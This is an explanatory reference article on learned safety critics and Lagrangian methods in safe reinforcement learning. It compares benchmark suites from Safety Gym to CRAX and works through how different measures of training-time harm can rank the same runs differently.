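# Learned Safety Critics on Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks: What the Evidence Shows

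## What is a safety critic, and what is it compared with?

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to lead to a failure. Researchers use safety critics in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns a task by trial and error. Some errors are too harmful to learn from in this way. A walking robot may break when it falls, and a robot arm may hit somebody. A safety critic is meant to reduce such failures while the agent is learning.

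Two prominent methods build on safety critics. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative safety critics, and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method of the same name. The main alternatives are Lagrangian methods, which penalise unsafe behaviour during training, and shields, which check each action before the agent carries it out. Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, is a common benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* adapted a car navigation task from it, but neither original paper ran the standard suite, so the evidence on these methods comes from several sets of tasks.

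### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings (such as its own position and speed, and the distance to nearby obstacles), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in every state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward per episode.

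One way to discourage an agent from touching hazards is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward each time it does. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) identify two problems with this method in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not hold the agent to a safety requirement during training, even if the final policy turns out well.

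They proposed instead that the field standardise on a separate signal, the cost, which is positive when the agent does something unsafe. The designer then sets a limit on it. This gives a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formulation that the survey by Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, traces to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and describes as the prevalent one in recent years:

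maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]  subject to  E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and the cost at each step, T is the last step of the episode, E is the average over many episodes, and d is the cost limit.

In the Safety Gym experiments of Ray and colleagues, the cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the limit on the average cost per episode is 25. An agent can therefore satisfy the constraint with unsafe interactions in 2.5% of its steps. It also satisfies the constraint if it has no unsafe interactions in 39 episodes but spends the entire fortieth inside a hazard.

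Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, objecting that CMDP methods bound only the expected total cost. Their method starts from a safety margin, a number that is negative in failure states. Instead of adding up costs, it takes the smaller of the present margin and the expected future value at every step, so good behaviour later cannot make up for a failure now. On tasks from the Gymnasium and Safety Gymnasium suites, they report near-zero violations in tests after training, but work on safety critics is mainly concerned with violations during training.

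Papers on safety critics mostly use a narrower version of the CMDP. Bharadhwaj and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues both give a failure a cost of 1 and end the episode there. Each episode's total cost is therefore either 0 or 1, so the average total cost is the probability of failure, and the limit on cost becomes a limit on that probability. A violation in these papers is a failed episode, whereas the Safety Gym cost counts unsafe steps, so neither figure can be converted into the other.

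### How one failure becomes a warning

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a learned function that predicts how much reward will follow from a given point. A safety critic predicts failure instead. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, defined theirs by a recursion, which Thananjeyan and colleagues then adopted for Recovery RL:

Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′,a′)]

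Q(s,a) is the estimated danger of taking action a in state s. The term c is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise, and the factor (1 − c) removes future danger from the sum after a failure, because the episode is over. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. E averages over both, since the environment and the policy may both be random. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the estimate by a fixed proportion for each step before the failure. If γ is 1, Q is the probability that the agent will eventually fail.

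Consider a short corridor with a pit at the end, five steps from the start. The policy always walks forward, and the critic begins with a value of 0 everywhere. The agent walks down the corridor once and falls in. In the pit, c is 1, so the value there is 1. One step before the pit, c is 0 and the recursion gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if γ is 0.9. Two steps before, it gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on back to the start:

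| Steps to the pit | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated danger | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

A single fall eventually puts a warning on every position in the corridor, including the start, where nothing bad has ever happened. If the program updates all positions together, using the values from the previous round, the warning moves back one position per round and reaches the start in the sixth. Real critics are neural networks, and training pushes their output towards the right-hand side of the recursion on random samples of stored experience, so the warning spreads more gradually. It also reaches similar states that the agent has never visited, where the estimate may be wrong.

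The value at the start is 0.59 although the fall is certain. A state from which the agent has a 66% chance of failing at the next step, and is otherwise safe, would get the same value. The estimate mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it will come, which matters for any threshold set on it. With γ at 0.9 and a threshold of 0.05, a certain failure 29 steps away counts as acceptable. Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount deliberately, to limit how far back the failure signal travels. They tune both γ and the threshold for each task before the agent starts on it, because tuning on the real task would be unsafe.

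The estimate also depends on the policy. Suppose the policy now leaves through a side door half the time, three steps before the pit. The danger at the start falls from 0.59 to about 0.30, although the agent's first step and the rest of the corridor are unchanged. A critic trained on data from an early, clumsy policy will rate even a cautious action as dangerous, because clumsy actions followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train their critic on the behaviour of a policy whose risky actions the critic has already screened out.

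In Safety Gym, episodes continue after a violation, so the recursion omits the factor (1 − c). The critic then estimates a discounted count of unsafe steps rather than a probability. This count can be far larger than 1 (up to 100 if γ is 0.99), so a threshold chosen for a probability has to be set again.

### Where the idea came from

Learned estimates of risk are older than deep learning. Srinivasan and colleagues cite Geibel and Wysotzki, who added a risk estimate to a standard learning algorithm in 2005, and Hans and colleagues, who in 2008 paired a learned "safety function" with a backup policy for leaving critical states.

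A more direct ancestor is the method in *Leave no Trace* (2017), by Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues. After each attempt at a task, somebody has to put the robot back where it started. To address this, they trained one policy to do the task and a second policy to undo it. Before the agent takes an action for the task, the program checks the value that the reset policy's critic gives to that action. If the value is too low, the reset policy takes over. The scale is the reverse of a safety critic's, so a high value means safety. With a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that the reset will succeed.

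In a small grid world, raising the minimum acceptable value from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. With a simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training. But an action the agent can undo is not quite the same as a safe action. Ray and colleagues object that a ban on irreversible actions also rules out good ones.

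Srinivasan and colleagues dropped the reset policy and predicted failure directly. In their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), the agent first learns the safety critic while practising an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. It then learns the target task while the critic screens its actions.

The tests of SQRL used three simulated tasks, none of them from Safety Gym: crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits, making a four-legged robot run at 0.4 instead of 0.3 metres per second, and turning a cube in a robot hand. With SQRL, the four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning the target task. It fell about three times as often with the same learning algorithm but no safety critic. The robot hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but it became better at turning the cube with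 the algorithm that had no safety critic.

These figures cover only the second phase, so they leave out failures during pretraining. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that an agent has to fail a few times if it learns only from its own experience and a failure signal. Pretraining moves those failures to a place where they do less harm. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the safety threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic is exactly right wherever the agent has been and that the pretraining data cover everything the agent will meet later. They do not make these assumptions in the experiments.

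### Four ways to act on an estimate of danger

An estimate of danger affects the agent's behaviour only if the designer connects the two. One way is to penalise danger during training. The training objective becomes the reward minus the estimated danger times a weight, called the multiplier. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier rises while the agent is over its limit. The penalty gradually shifts the policy towards less dangerous actions, but it doesn't block any particular dangerous action. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the agent may break the constraint during learning if the multiplier is too small, and may learn too slowly if the multiplier starts out too large.

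An action filter checks each action the policy proposes before the agent takes it, and rejects the action if its estimated danger is above a threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues sample several candidate actions, discard those above the threshold and choose among the rest. Bharadhwaj and colleagues sample up to 100 times and take the least dangerous action that passes.

When no candidate passes, both methods choose the action with the lowest estimated danger. The method in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026), designed for agents that see only part of their surroundings, does the same. In the SQRL experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot, but it earned little further reward in that episode.

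The designer can make the agent more cautious by lowering the threshold. In the lava task, the SQRL agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits at 0.2. But the filter depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic underestimates the danger of an action, the filter allows it, and if the critic overestimates danger everywhere, the agent can do very little.

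The designer can also hand control to a recovery policy, a second policy that steers the agent back to safer states when the estimated danger of a proposed action is too high. Another option is a shield, which checks each proposed action against a safety rule, using a given or learned model, and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Shields and filters can overlap. *ProSh* (2025) presents a shielding method that relies on a learned cost critic, and its safety guarantee during training depends on how accurate that critic is.

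### Lagrangian methods have critics too

Lagrangian methods of the common actor-critic type often learn one critic for reward and another for cost, according to Kushwaha and colleagues. Comparing a safety critic with a Lagrangian method therefore usually means comparing two agents that both estimate danger.

PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline on Safety Gym, is a good example. It adds a cost penalty to PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, meaning one that learns only from the current policy's data. In the software library OmniSafe, the documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* lists an update of the cost critic right beside the update of the reward critic. The algorithm uses the two critics to work out two "advantages" for each action: how much more reward, and how much more cost, the action brings than the policy's average in that state. OmniSafe's code then trains the policy on

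reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

where λ is the multiplier. The cost critic shapes the policy between episodes and plays no part in the choice of actions during one.

Two methods that filter actions with a safety critic also use a Lagrangian penalty. Srinivasan and colleagues add one to the policy's objective in the second phase, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues use their conservative critic both to filter actions and in a Lagrangian policy update. A result in favour of either method is therefore partly evidence for a Lagrangian penalty.

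These comparisons, then, mostly test how best to use a critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues designed their experiments with this in mind. On six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks of their own, they gave Recovery RL, SQRL and several penalty methods the same safety critic, pretrained on the same data. The only exceptions were an agent trained without regard to safety and one with a fixed penalty in its reward.

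A comparison between a safety-critic method and PPO-Lagrangian is harder to interpret because the two can learn from different data. PPO-Lagrangian learns its cost critic from scratch, using only fresh data. A safety critic can usually learn from stored data too, and sometimes from examples of failure collected beforehand. If the safety-critic method has fewer violations, the extra data may be the reason, but the filter or the recovery policy may equally be.

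## What do Safety Gym and its successors measure?

Any comparison between a safety critic and a Lagrangian method also depends on the tasks. Benchmark designers decide which events are unsafe, what cost to assign each one, and whether the episode continues afterwards. Experimenters then decide how to add up the costs. These choices vary considerably between suites.

### Inside Safety Gym

Each Safety Gym environment puts one of three simulated robots in a cluttered arena. Point moves on a flat plane, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independent wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that random movements should keep it on its feet, and falling over is not one of the suite's dangers.

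The robot has one of three tasks. In Goal, it travels to a marked spot, and a new spot appears elsewhere each time it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever button lights up. In Push, it moves a box to a marked spot. It may meet hazards (circles on the ground that it can drive through), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. In Button, pressing the wrong button is also unsafe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the suite, describes unsafe behaviour as running into clutter.

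Each of the nine pairs of robot and task comes at three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has no unsafe objects and is for debugging. Level 1 has some unsafe objects and level 2 has many, which makes 18 constrained environments. At level 1, the robot can hit the single vase in Goal or the single pillar in Push without penalty.

Safety Gym rearranges the objects at random at the start of every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe route. It has to rely on its sensors, including a simulated lidar that detects each kind of object separately. A safety critic trained here must therefore learn which sensor readings signal danger. Ray and colleagues did not set aside any layouts for testing, but the positions vary continuously, so an agent will practically never see the same layout twice.

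Every unsafe step has a cost of 1, whether the robot breaks a vase or clips the edge of a hazard. The total cost therefore depends more on how long a violation lasts than on how severe it is. A robot that takes 30 steps to cross a hazard accumulates a cost of 30, while a hard collision that lasts a single step adds 1.

In Safety Gym, an unsafe contact does not end the episode, so the robot can drive through a hazard and go on earning reward. The quickest route to the goal often leads through the clutter. In the tasks of Bharadhwaj and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues, a failure ends the episode, and the agent loses whatever it could have earned in the remaining steps. If that reward is positive, even an agent that ignores safety has an incentive to avoid failure, which Safety Gym does not provide. If every step brings a negative reward, ending the episode early may instead increase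 the agent's total reward.

The limit of 25 per episode belongs to the experiments of Ray and colleagues and not to the suite, which leaves that choice to the designer. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so an agent that used its full allowance throughout would take

25 × 10,000 = 250,000 unsafe steps

and would still satisfy the constraint on average. Doggo trained for ten times as long, which raises the allowance to 2.5 million.

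### What the later suites changed

The later suites all measure safety separately from reward, but they differ in what counts as unsafe and how much unsafe behavior they allow.

The first obstacle was that Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that was proprietary at the time. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) provides a free alternative with four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") and four tasks, for a total of 16 environments. In Circle, the robot must go round a circle without leaving a safe zone. In Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. Reach resembles Safety Gym's Goal, and Run combines a corridor with a speed limit.

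The cost limits in Bullet-Safety-Gym range from 0.2 to 25 per episode. The lowest applies to Gather, where each bomb adds a cost of 1, so the agent may touch one bomb every five episodes on average. Episodes last from 250 to 1,000 steps. At a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a limit of 25 therefore allows the ball to be unsafe in 10% of its steps in Run, but the ant in only 2.5%.

Gronauer also deliberately judges safety only at the end of training, after switching off random exploration. This makes sense if the agent learns in a simulator and only the finished policy runs on a real robot. But it leaves out the failures during training that safety critics are supposed to prevent.

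Control engineers usually have equations for the machine they want to control, but Safety Gym doesn't use them. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) gives the controller the equations of motion along with the task. Its systems are simple: a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves either along a vertical line or in a vertical plane. The controller must either hold the system steady or follow a path.

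Constraints in safe-control-gym apply at every step, with no budget for violations. Yuan and colleagues report the fraction of time a controller violates the constraints. The suite can also add noise, outside forces such as wind, or errors in the assumed mass and length of the parts, so researchers can test a safety method whose model is wrong. One version of the pole-balancing task ends the episode when the pole tips too far.

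*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with robot arms, a drone and several walking robots. It also adds tasks in which the robot chases moving targets or keeps them out of a protected area. Some of the dangers, called ghosts, move slowly towards the robot, so standing still is no longer safe. The suite offers 72 ready-made combinations of robot, task and danger. Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero for every safe method in their experiments.

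*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct successor to Safety Gym. It moved the tasks to the current version of MuJoCo because Safety Gym depends on connecting software that lost its support after 2021. It keeps the three original robots, makes Point and Car shake less, and adds a racing car and an ant. It also has tasks with camera images and tasks in which several agents each control part of one body. In other tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball while one finger joint must stay within half its normal range.

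Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks reward the robot for moving fast and assign a cost when it exceeds the limit. Because the cost depends on the robot's own motion rather than on an object some distance away, a critic probably doesn't have to predict as far ahead as it does in a field of hazards. Results on these tasks may therefore not carry over to navigation, even within the same suite.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) builds six safety tasks in the video game Doom, which the agent sees in first person. Each task has three levels of difficulty, and the harder levels often add new mechanics, such as moving platforms. The cost depends on how bad the damage is. In one task the agent climbs down into a cave, and longer falls incur higher costs. In another it fires rockets at distant targets, and the cost rises with the number of bystanders it hits. In a third it collects weapons,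 and if it takes too many it incurs a cost and also slows down, which makes the rest of the task harder.

HASARD episodes last 2,100 steps unless they end early, and Tomilin and colleagues set each task's cost limit by experiment. They also provide stricter versions of the tasks, in which any violation has immediate consequences. They intend these for applications with no margin for error, such as controlling a nuclear reactor.

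The newest of these suites, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), runs its physics simulation on graphics processors and at its peak is 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium. It has eight tasks and eight robot bodies, again with three levels of difficulty. Some tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium. In the new ones, a humanoid must walk under a low ceiling, a six-legged "spider" must keep certain feet off the ground, a two-legged walker must step around danger zones, and a robot arm must reach a target without touching marked areas.

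Some CRAX costs are graded too. For the round hazards that a robot can pass through, the cost at each step is

c = w × max(0, 1 − distance from the centre / radius)

where w is a fixed weight. The cost is w at the centre, half of w midway to the edge and 0 at the edge. The limit is 25 per episode, as in Safety Gym, but at a weight of 1 a robot could spend 50 steps midway into a hazard before reaching it. In Safety Gym, 25 steps anywhere in the circle would be enough. Tomilin and colleagues also made several of the inherited tasks harder, and they warn that scores on these are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results.

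CRAX also differs from Safety Gym in how episodes end. Contact with a hazard does not end an episode, but a fall does, for robots that can lose their balance. A robot that falls after 100 steps has had only 100 steps in which to break a speed limit, so its total cost may be very low. It will also have earned little reward, so the two figures should be read together. Only the task with danger zones on the path adds a cost for falling.

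### Few suites include the methods in question

Each suite comes with results for standard algorithms, called baselines. For Safety Gym these are PPO, the related on-policy algorithm TRPO, Lagrangian versions of both, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the weight on cost at each policy update. None of these algorithms checks an action before the agent takes it.

CPO originally used a learned failure predictor to adjust the cost signal. Ray and colleagues left this predictor out of their version, and Gronauer used a similarly simplified CPO. The best-known baselines in the field therefore lack this early component, which resembles a safety critic.

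Safety-Gymnasium comes with a library of 16 algorithms, but again there is no action filter, recovery policy or shield among them. The same is true of the baselines in HASARD and CRAX. The exceptions are safe-control-gym and GUARD:

| Suite | What incurs a cost | Cost limit per episode | Baselines that change actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Each unsafe step costs 1 | 25 | None |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Leaving a zone, speeding, touching obstacles or bombs | 0.2 to 25 | None |
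| safe-control-gym | Breaking a constraint at any step | No budget | Safety layer, two model-based filters |
| GUARD | Touching or entering dangers, some of which move | 0 | Safety layer, critic-based correction |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Unsafe contact, speeding, restricted joints | 25 | None |
| HASARD | Damage, often graded by severity | Set for each task | None |
| CRAX | Hazards, speed, height, forbidden contact or leaving an area, partly graded | 25 | None |

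The model-based filters in safe-control-gym are shields as this reference uses the term. One, model predictive safety certification, uses the equations of motion to predict the system's motion several steps ahead. If the proposed action would lead to a violation, the filter makes the smallest change that avoids it. The other uses a control barrier function, a mathematical description of a safe region, to keep the system inside that region. Both depend on knowledge of the system that an agent in Safety Gym doesn't have, although a neural network can learn to correct some of the errors in the model.

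Both suites offer a safety layer, which is a learned component but not a safety critic. GUARD's version estimates the next step's cost as the current cost plus a term linear in the action, then picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps this estimate within the limit. In the corridor with the pit, where the cost is 0 until the agent falls, such a layer would predict no cost until the last step before the fall. That is soon enough if the agent can stop at once, but not if it has momentum.

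GUARD also includes the only baseline in these suites that corrects actions with a learned critic of future cost. The method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), starts from the action that the policy proposes and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate:

new action = old action − step size × (slope of the estimated cost with respect to the action)

A filter like the one Bharadhwaj and colleagues use samples new actions until one passes, whereas USL corrects the original action. Both methods fail in the same way if the critic is wrong.

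In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents with the safety layer or USL learn with plain TRPO and no safety constraint for the first third of the run, which supplies the data for pretraining the safety component. Any measure that covers the whole run includes this unsafe third, however well the safety component works afterwards. A Lagrangian agent, by contrast, is under its constraint from the first step.

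Ray and colleagues also warn that methods which replace a proposed action with a nearby safe one can be sensitive to how a robot's controls are represented as numbers, because the representation determines which actions count as near. They chose their own representation partly by hand and say it may not be the best one.

None of the seven suites includes a recovery policy among its baselines, so the evidence on Recovery RL and conservative safety critics has to come from papers with their own implementations.

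### Five ways to add up the harm

When OpenAI announced Safety Gym, it suggested that measures of safety might one day help developers test their systems and governments set standards. The choice of measure matters for both purposes, and at least five appear in the literature.

The simplest measure is the final episodic cost, which is the average total cost per episode after training. Ji and colleagues report it as a multiple of the limit of 25, so a value of 1 means the policy is exactly at the limit. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues average it over 128 test episodes. It is the right measure for someone who wants to use the finished policy and doesn't mind the costs incurred during training.

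Failure counts measure safety during training. Several papers before Safety Gym counted how often the agent entered an unwanted state throughout training, while others only compared spikes in the learning curves. Papers on safety critics mostly count failed episodes. A count is easy to understand, but an agent can get a perfect score by doing nothing.

In their Recovery RL experiments, Thananjeyan and colleagues divide the number of successes so far in training by the number of violations, so an agent that never moves scores nothing. But this ratio doesn't show how many violations occurred. An agent with 500 successes and 10 violations has a ratio of 50, and so does one with 50 successes and one violation. If each violation destroys a robot, the first agent has destroyed nine more robots than the second. The ratio is also unstable when violations are rare, since a second violation halves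 it.

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. They call this choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe events happened. Unlike a total, it allows comparisons between runs of somewhat different lengths. It also includes all costs, not only those above the limit, on the grounds that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. It is also easy to check against the limit, because the average training episode satisfied the constraint if the cost rate times the episode length is at most the limit. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, the cost rate can be at most 0.025.

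"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which introduced Safety Gym, acknowledges that an agent whose cost swings wildly may have the same cost rate as one whose cost never changes, although the steady agent is clearly preferable. It also notes that a much longer run can "average away" a bad start.

Ray and colleagues rank any agent whose final policy satisfies the constraint above any agent whose final policy doesn't. Among agents that satisfy it, one beats another if it has a higher reward or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. Before averaging over environments, they divide each result by the one for PPO without constraints. A normalised cost rate of 0.25 is a quarter of PPO's cost rate, which means more unsafe steps in a crowded arena than in a sparse one.

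The fifth measure, cumulative violation, comes from CRAX and counts only the excess over the limit:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, C − d) / d

C is the average cost per episode at a given point in training, and d is the limit. The result is 0 if the agent never exceeds the limit, and 0.5 if it exceeds the limit by half on average. An agent that stays just under the limit gets the same perfect score as one that incurs no cost. Because the formula divides by d, it doesn't work for a limit of zero, such as the one in GUARD.

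Ray and colleagues also want a measure of safety during training to include everything the agent did, rather than its behaviour in separate tests. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues instead calculate cumulative violation from the cost in periodic evaluations during training. Unsafe steps between two evaluations affect the result only if the next evaluation shows similar behaviour.

### Two runs with the same cost rate

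Suppose two training runs each last 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Run A incurs a cost of 100 per episode for the first 2,000 episodes and 5 per episode after that. Run B incurs a cost of 24 per episode throughout.

Run A has a total cost of 2,000 × 100 + 8,000 × 5 = 240,000, and run B has the same total, 10,000 × 24. Over 10 million steps, both have a cost rate of 0.024, just under the threshold. Run A exceeds the limit of 25 by 75 for a fifth of training, so its average excess is 15 and its cumulative violation is 15 / 25 = 0.6. Run B never exceeds the limit, so its cumulative violation is 0.

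| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost in training | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Final episodic cost | 5 | 24 |
| Cumulative violation | 0.6 | 0 |

Run A is better by final cost, run B is better by cumulative violation, and they tie on cost rate. If the two agents also earn the same reward, neither beats the other under the Safety Gym rule. Run A is the better choice for someone who trains in a simulator and then installs the policy in a real robot. If training takes place on a real robot that can survive 25 knocks between repairs but not 100, only run B is acceptable.

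A third run could alternate between long, equal stretches at 0 and 48. Its cost rate would again be 0.024, and its cumulative violation would be 0.46. Its final cost would be either 0 or 48, depending on when training stopped. Ray and colleagues concede this weakness of final cost.

Longer training can also lower both measures. If run A continues at 5 unsafe steps per episode until it reaches 100,000 episodes, its cost rate falls to about 0.007 and its cumulative violation to 0.06, even though the 200,000 unsafe steps at the beginning still count toward both.

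None of these figures shows how many episodes contained an unsafe step. In run B, the agent might take 24 unsafe steps in every episode, or it might spend 240 whole episodes inside a hazard and take no unsafe steps in the other 9,760. Run A has the same total, so if any episode with an unsafe step counts as a violation, either run could have anywhere from 240 to 10,000 violations.

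## How well do Lagrangian methods do on these suites?

Lagrangian methods usually finish training with a cost near the limit, but they often exceed the limit earlier in training because of the rule that adjusts the multiplier. In papers on these methods, a violation usually means that the average cost per episode is above the limit, not that a single step was unsafe.

### How the multiplier works

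Ray and colleagues write the Lagrangian problem as

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0 of  f(θ) − λ·g(θ)

Here θ is the weights of the policy's neural network, f is the expected total reward, g is the amount by which the expected total cost exceeds the limit, and λ is the multiplier. If a policy is over the limit, g is positive and the inner minimum is minus infinity, because λ can be arbitrarily large. If the policy is within the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0 and only the reward remains. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within the limit.

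No program can try every λ for every policy, so training alternates between two small steps. It changes the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, and it changes λ according to the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + K × (C − d))

where C is the measured cost per episode, d is the limit and K sets the size of the step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. The price rises while the agent is over budget and can fall once it is under.

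A simple model shows what goes wrong. Suppose the limit is 25 and K is 0.05. At each update, the pursuit of reward adds 20 to the cost per episode, because the quickest routes lead through hazards, and each unit of λ takes 20 off. The two effects cancel out at λ = 1. The cost has just reached the limit, and λ is still 0:

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | 25 | 45 | 45 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
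| New multiplier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At update 2, the cost is 20 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.05 × 20 = 1. That is enough to stop the cost from rising but not to bring it down, so λ rises again, to 2. By update 4, the cost is back at the limit. But λ falls only when the cost is below the limit, so it stays at 2 and the cost keeps dropping, to 5. By update 7, λ is back at 0 and the cycle starts again.

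The average cost over the cycle is exactly 25, so this run has an acceptable cost rate. But its cost exceeds the limit by 20 at a third of its updates, and its cumulative violation is 0.27.

In this model the oscillations never fade. In real training they may die out, but *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. In the Button task with the four-legged Doggo robot, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

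Even without oscillation, a multiplier that starts at 0 can rise only after the cost has exceeded the limit. Stooke and colleagues also point out that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Training may therefore produce many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

An agent can also violate the cost limit late in training, when it learns a new skill. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower zone. With a Lagrangian method, the ant kept roughly to the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The cost then shot up faster than the multiplier could adjust. In two simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could also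 reduce the reward substantially.

### The first Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues published the first results for Safety Gym in 2019. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and trained it with three seeds in each of the 18 constrained environments. The scores below are averages relative to unconstrained PPO. Return is the total reward per episode, and excess cost is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

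| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

PPO-Lagrangian eliminated more than 97% of the excess cost but lost three quarters of the return. Its cost rate was about a quarter of PPO's, but the average training episode may still have exceeded the limit.

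Averaging hides large differences between environments. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.354 at level 1 but only 0.126 at level 2. Its cost with Doggo was low, but this is no great achievement because its return was 0.0. PPO without constraints learned to walk and earn reward with the same robot.

CPO earned much more reward than either Lagrangian method. But its final policies exceeded the cost limit in nearly all environments, and with Doggo its excess cost was slightly higher than unconstrained PPO's. CPO therefore ranks below the Lagrangian methods under the Safety Gym rule for comparing agents.

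### Why CPO fell short of its earlier results

These results contradicted the paper that introduced CPO, and Joshua Achiam was an author of both. Achiam and colleagues had designed CPO so that every policy during training, and not only the last, would come close to satisfying the constraint. At each update, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions:

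measured cost + predicted change in cost ≤ d

difference between the old and new policies ≤ δ

The difference measures how much the probabilities of actions have changed. It is capped at δ to keep the step small, because the predictions are accurate only for policies similar to the old one.

With a single constraint, a formula gives the multiplier for this step directly. CPO calculates it from scratch at every update. In the model above, it would set λ to 1 as soon as the cost reached the limit, provided its predictions were right. If no policy it can reach in one update satisfies the constraint, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues call this recovery, although CPO has no separate recovery policy.

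CPO comes with a proven bound on how far one update can exceed the limit:

excess ≤ √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. The bound can be very loose. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cost can't exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing in this case.

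In the 2017 experiments by Achiam and colleagues, CPO did well on Circle, in which an ant-like robot learned to run, and Gather, which had apples and bombs. In the simpler versions, with a point-like robot, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit. The Lagrangian method frequently overcorrected or undercorrected, although its policy updates were equivalent to CPO's.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure on Safety Gym to approximation errors, and infer that Safety Gym's environments are harder than those in the earlier tests. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, give a more specific explanation. CPO relies on noisy estimates of how each action affects cost, and the constraint has no influence on an update until the policy is close to the limit, when a small error is enough to push the policy over that limit.

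The difficulty of Safety Gym is probably not the whole explanation. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that CPO missed the limit on all four tasks tested, which were drawn from both Safety Gym and the older Circle task.

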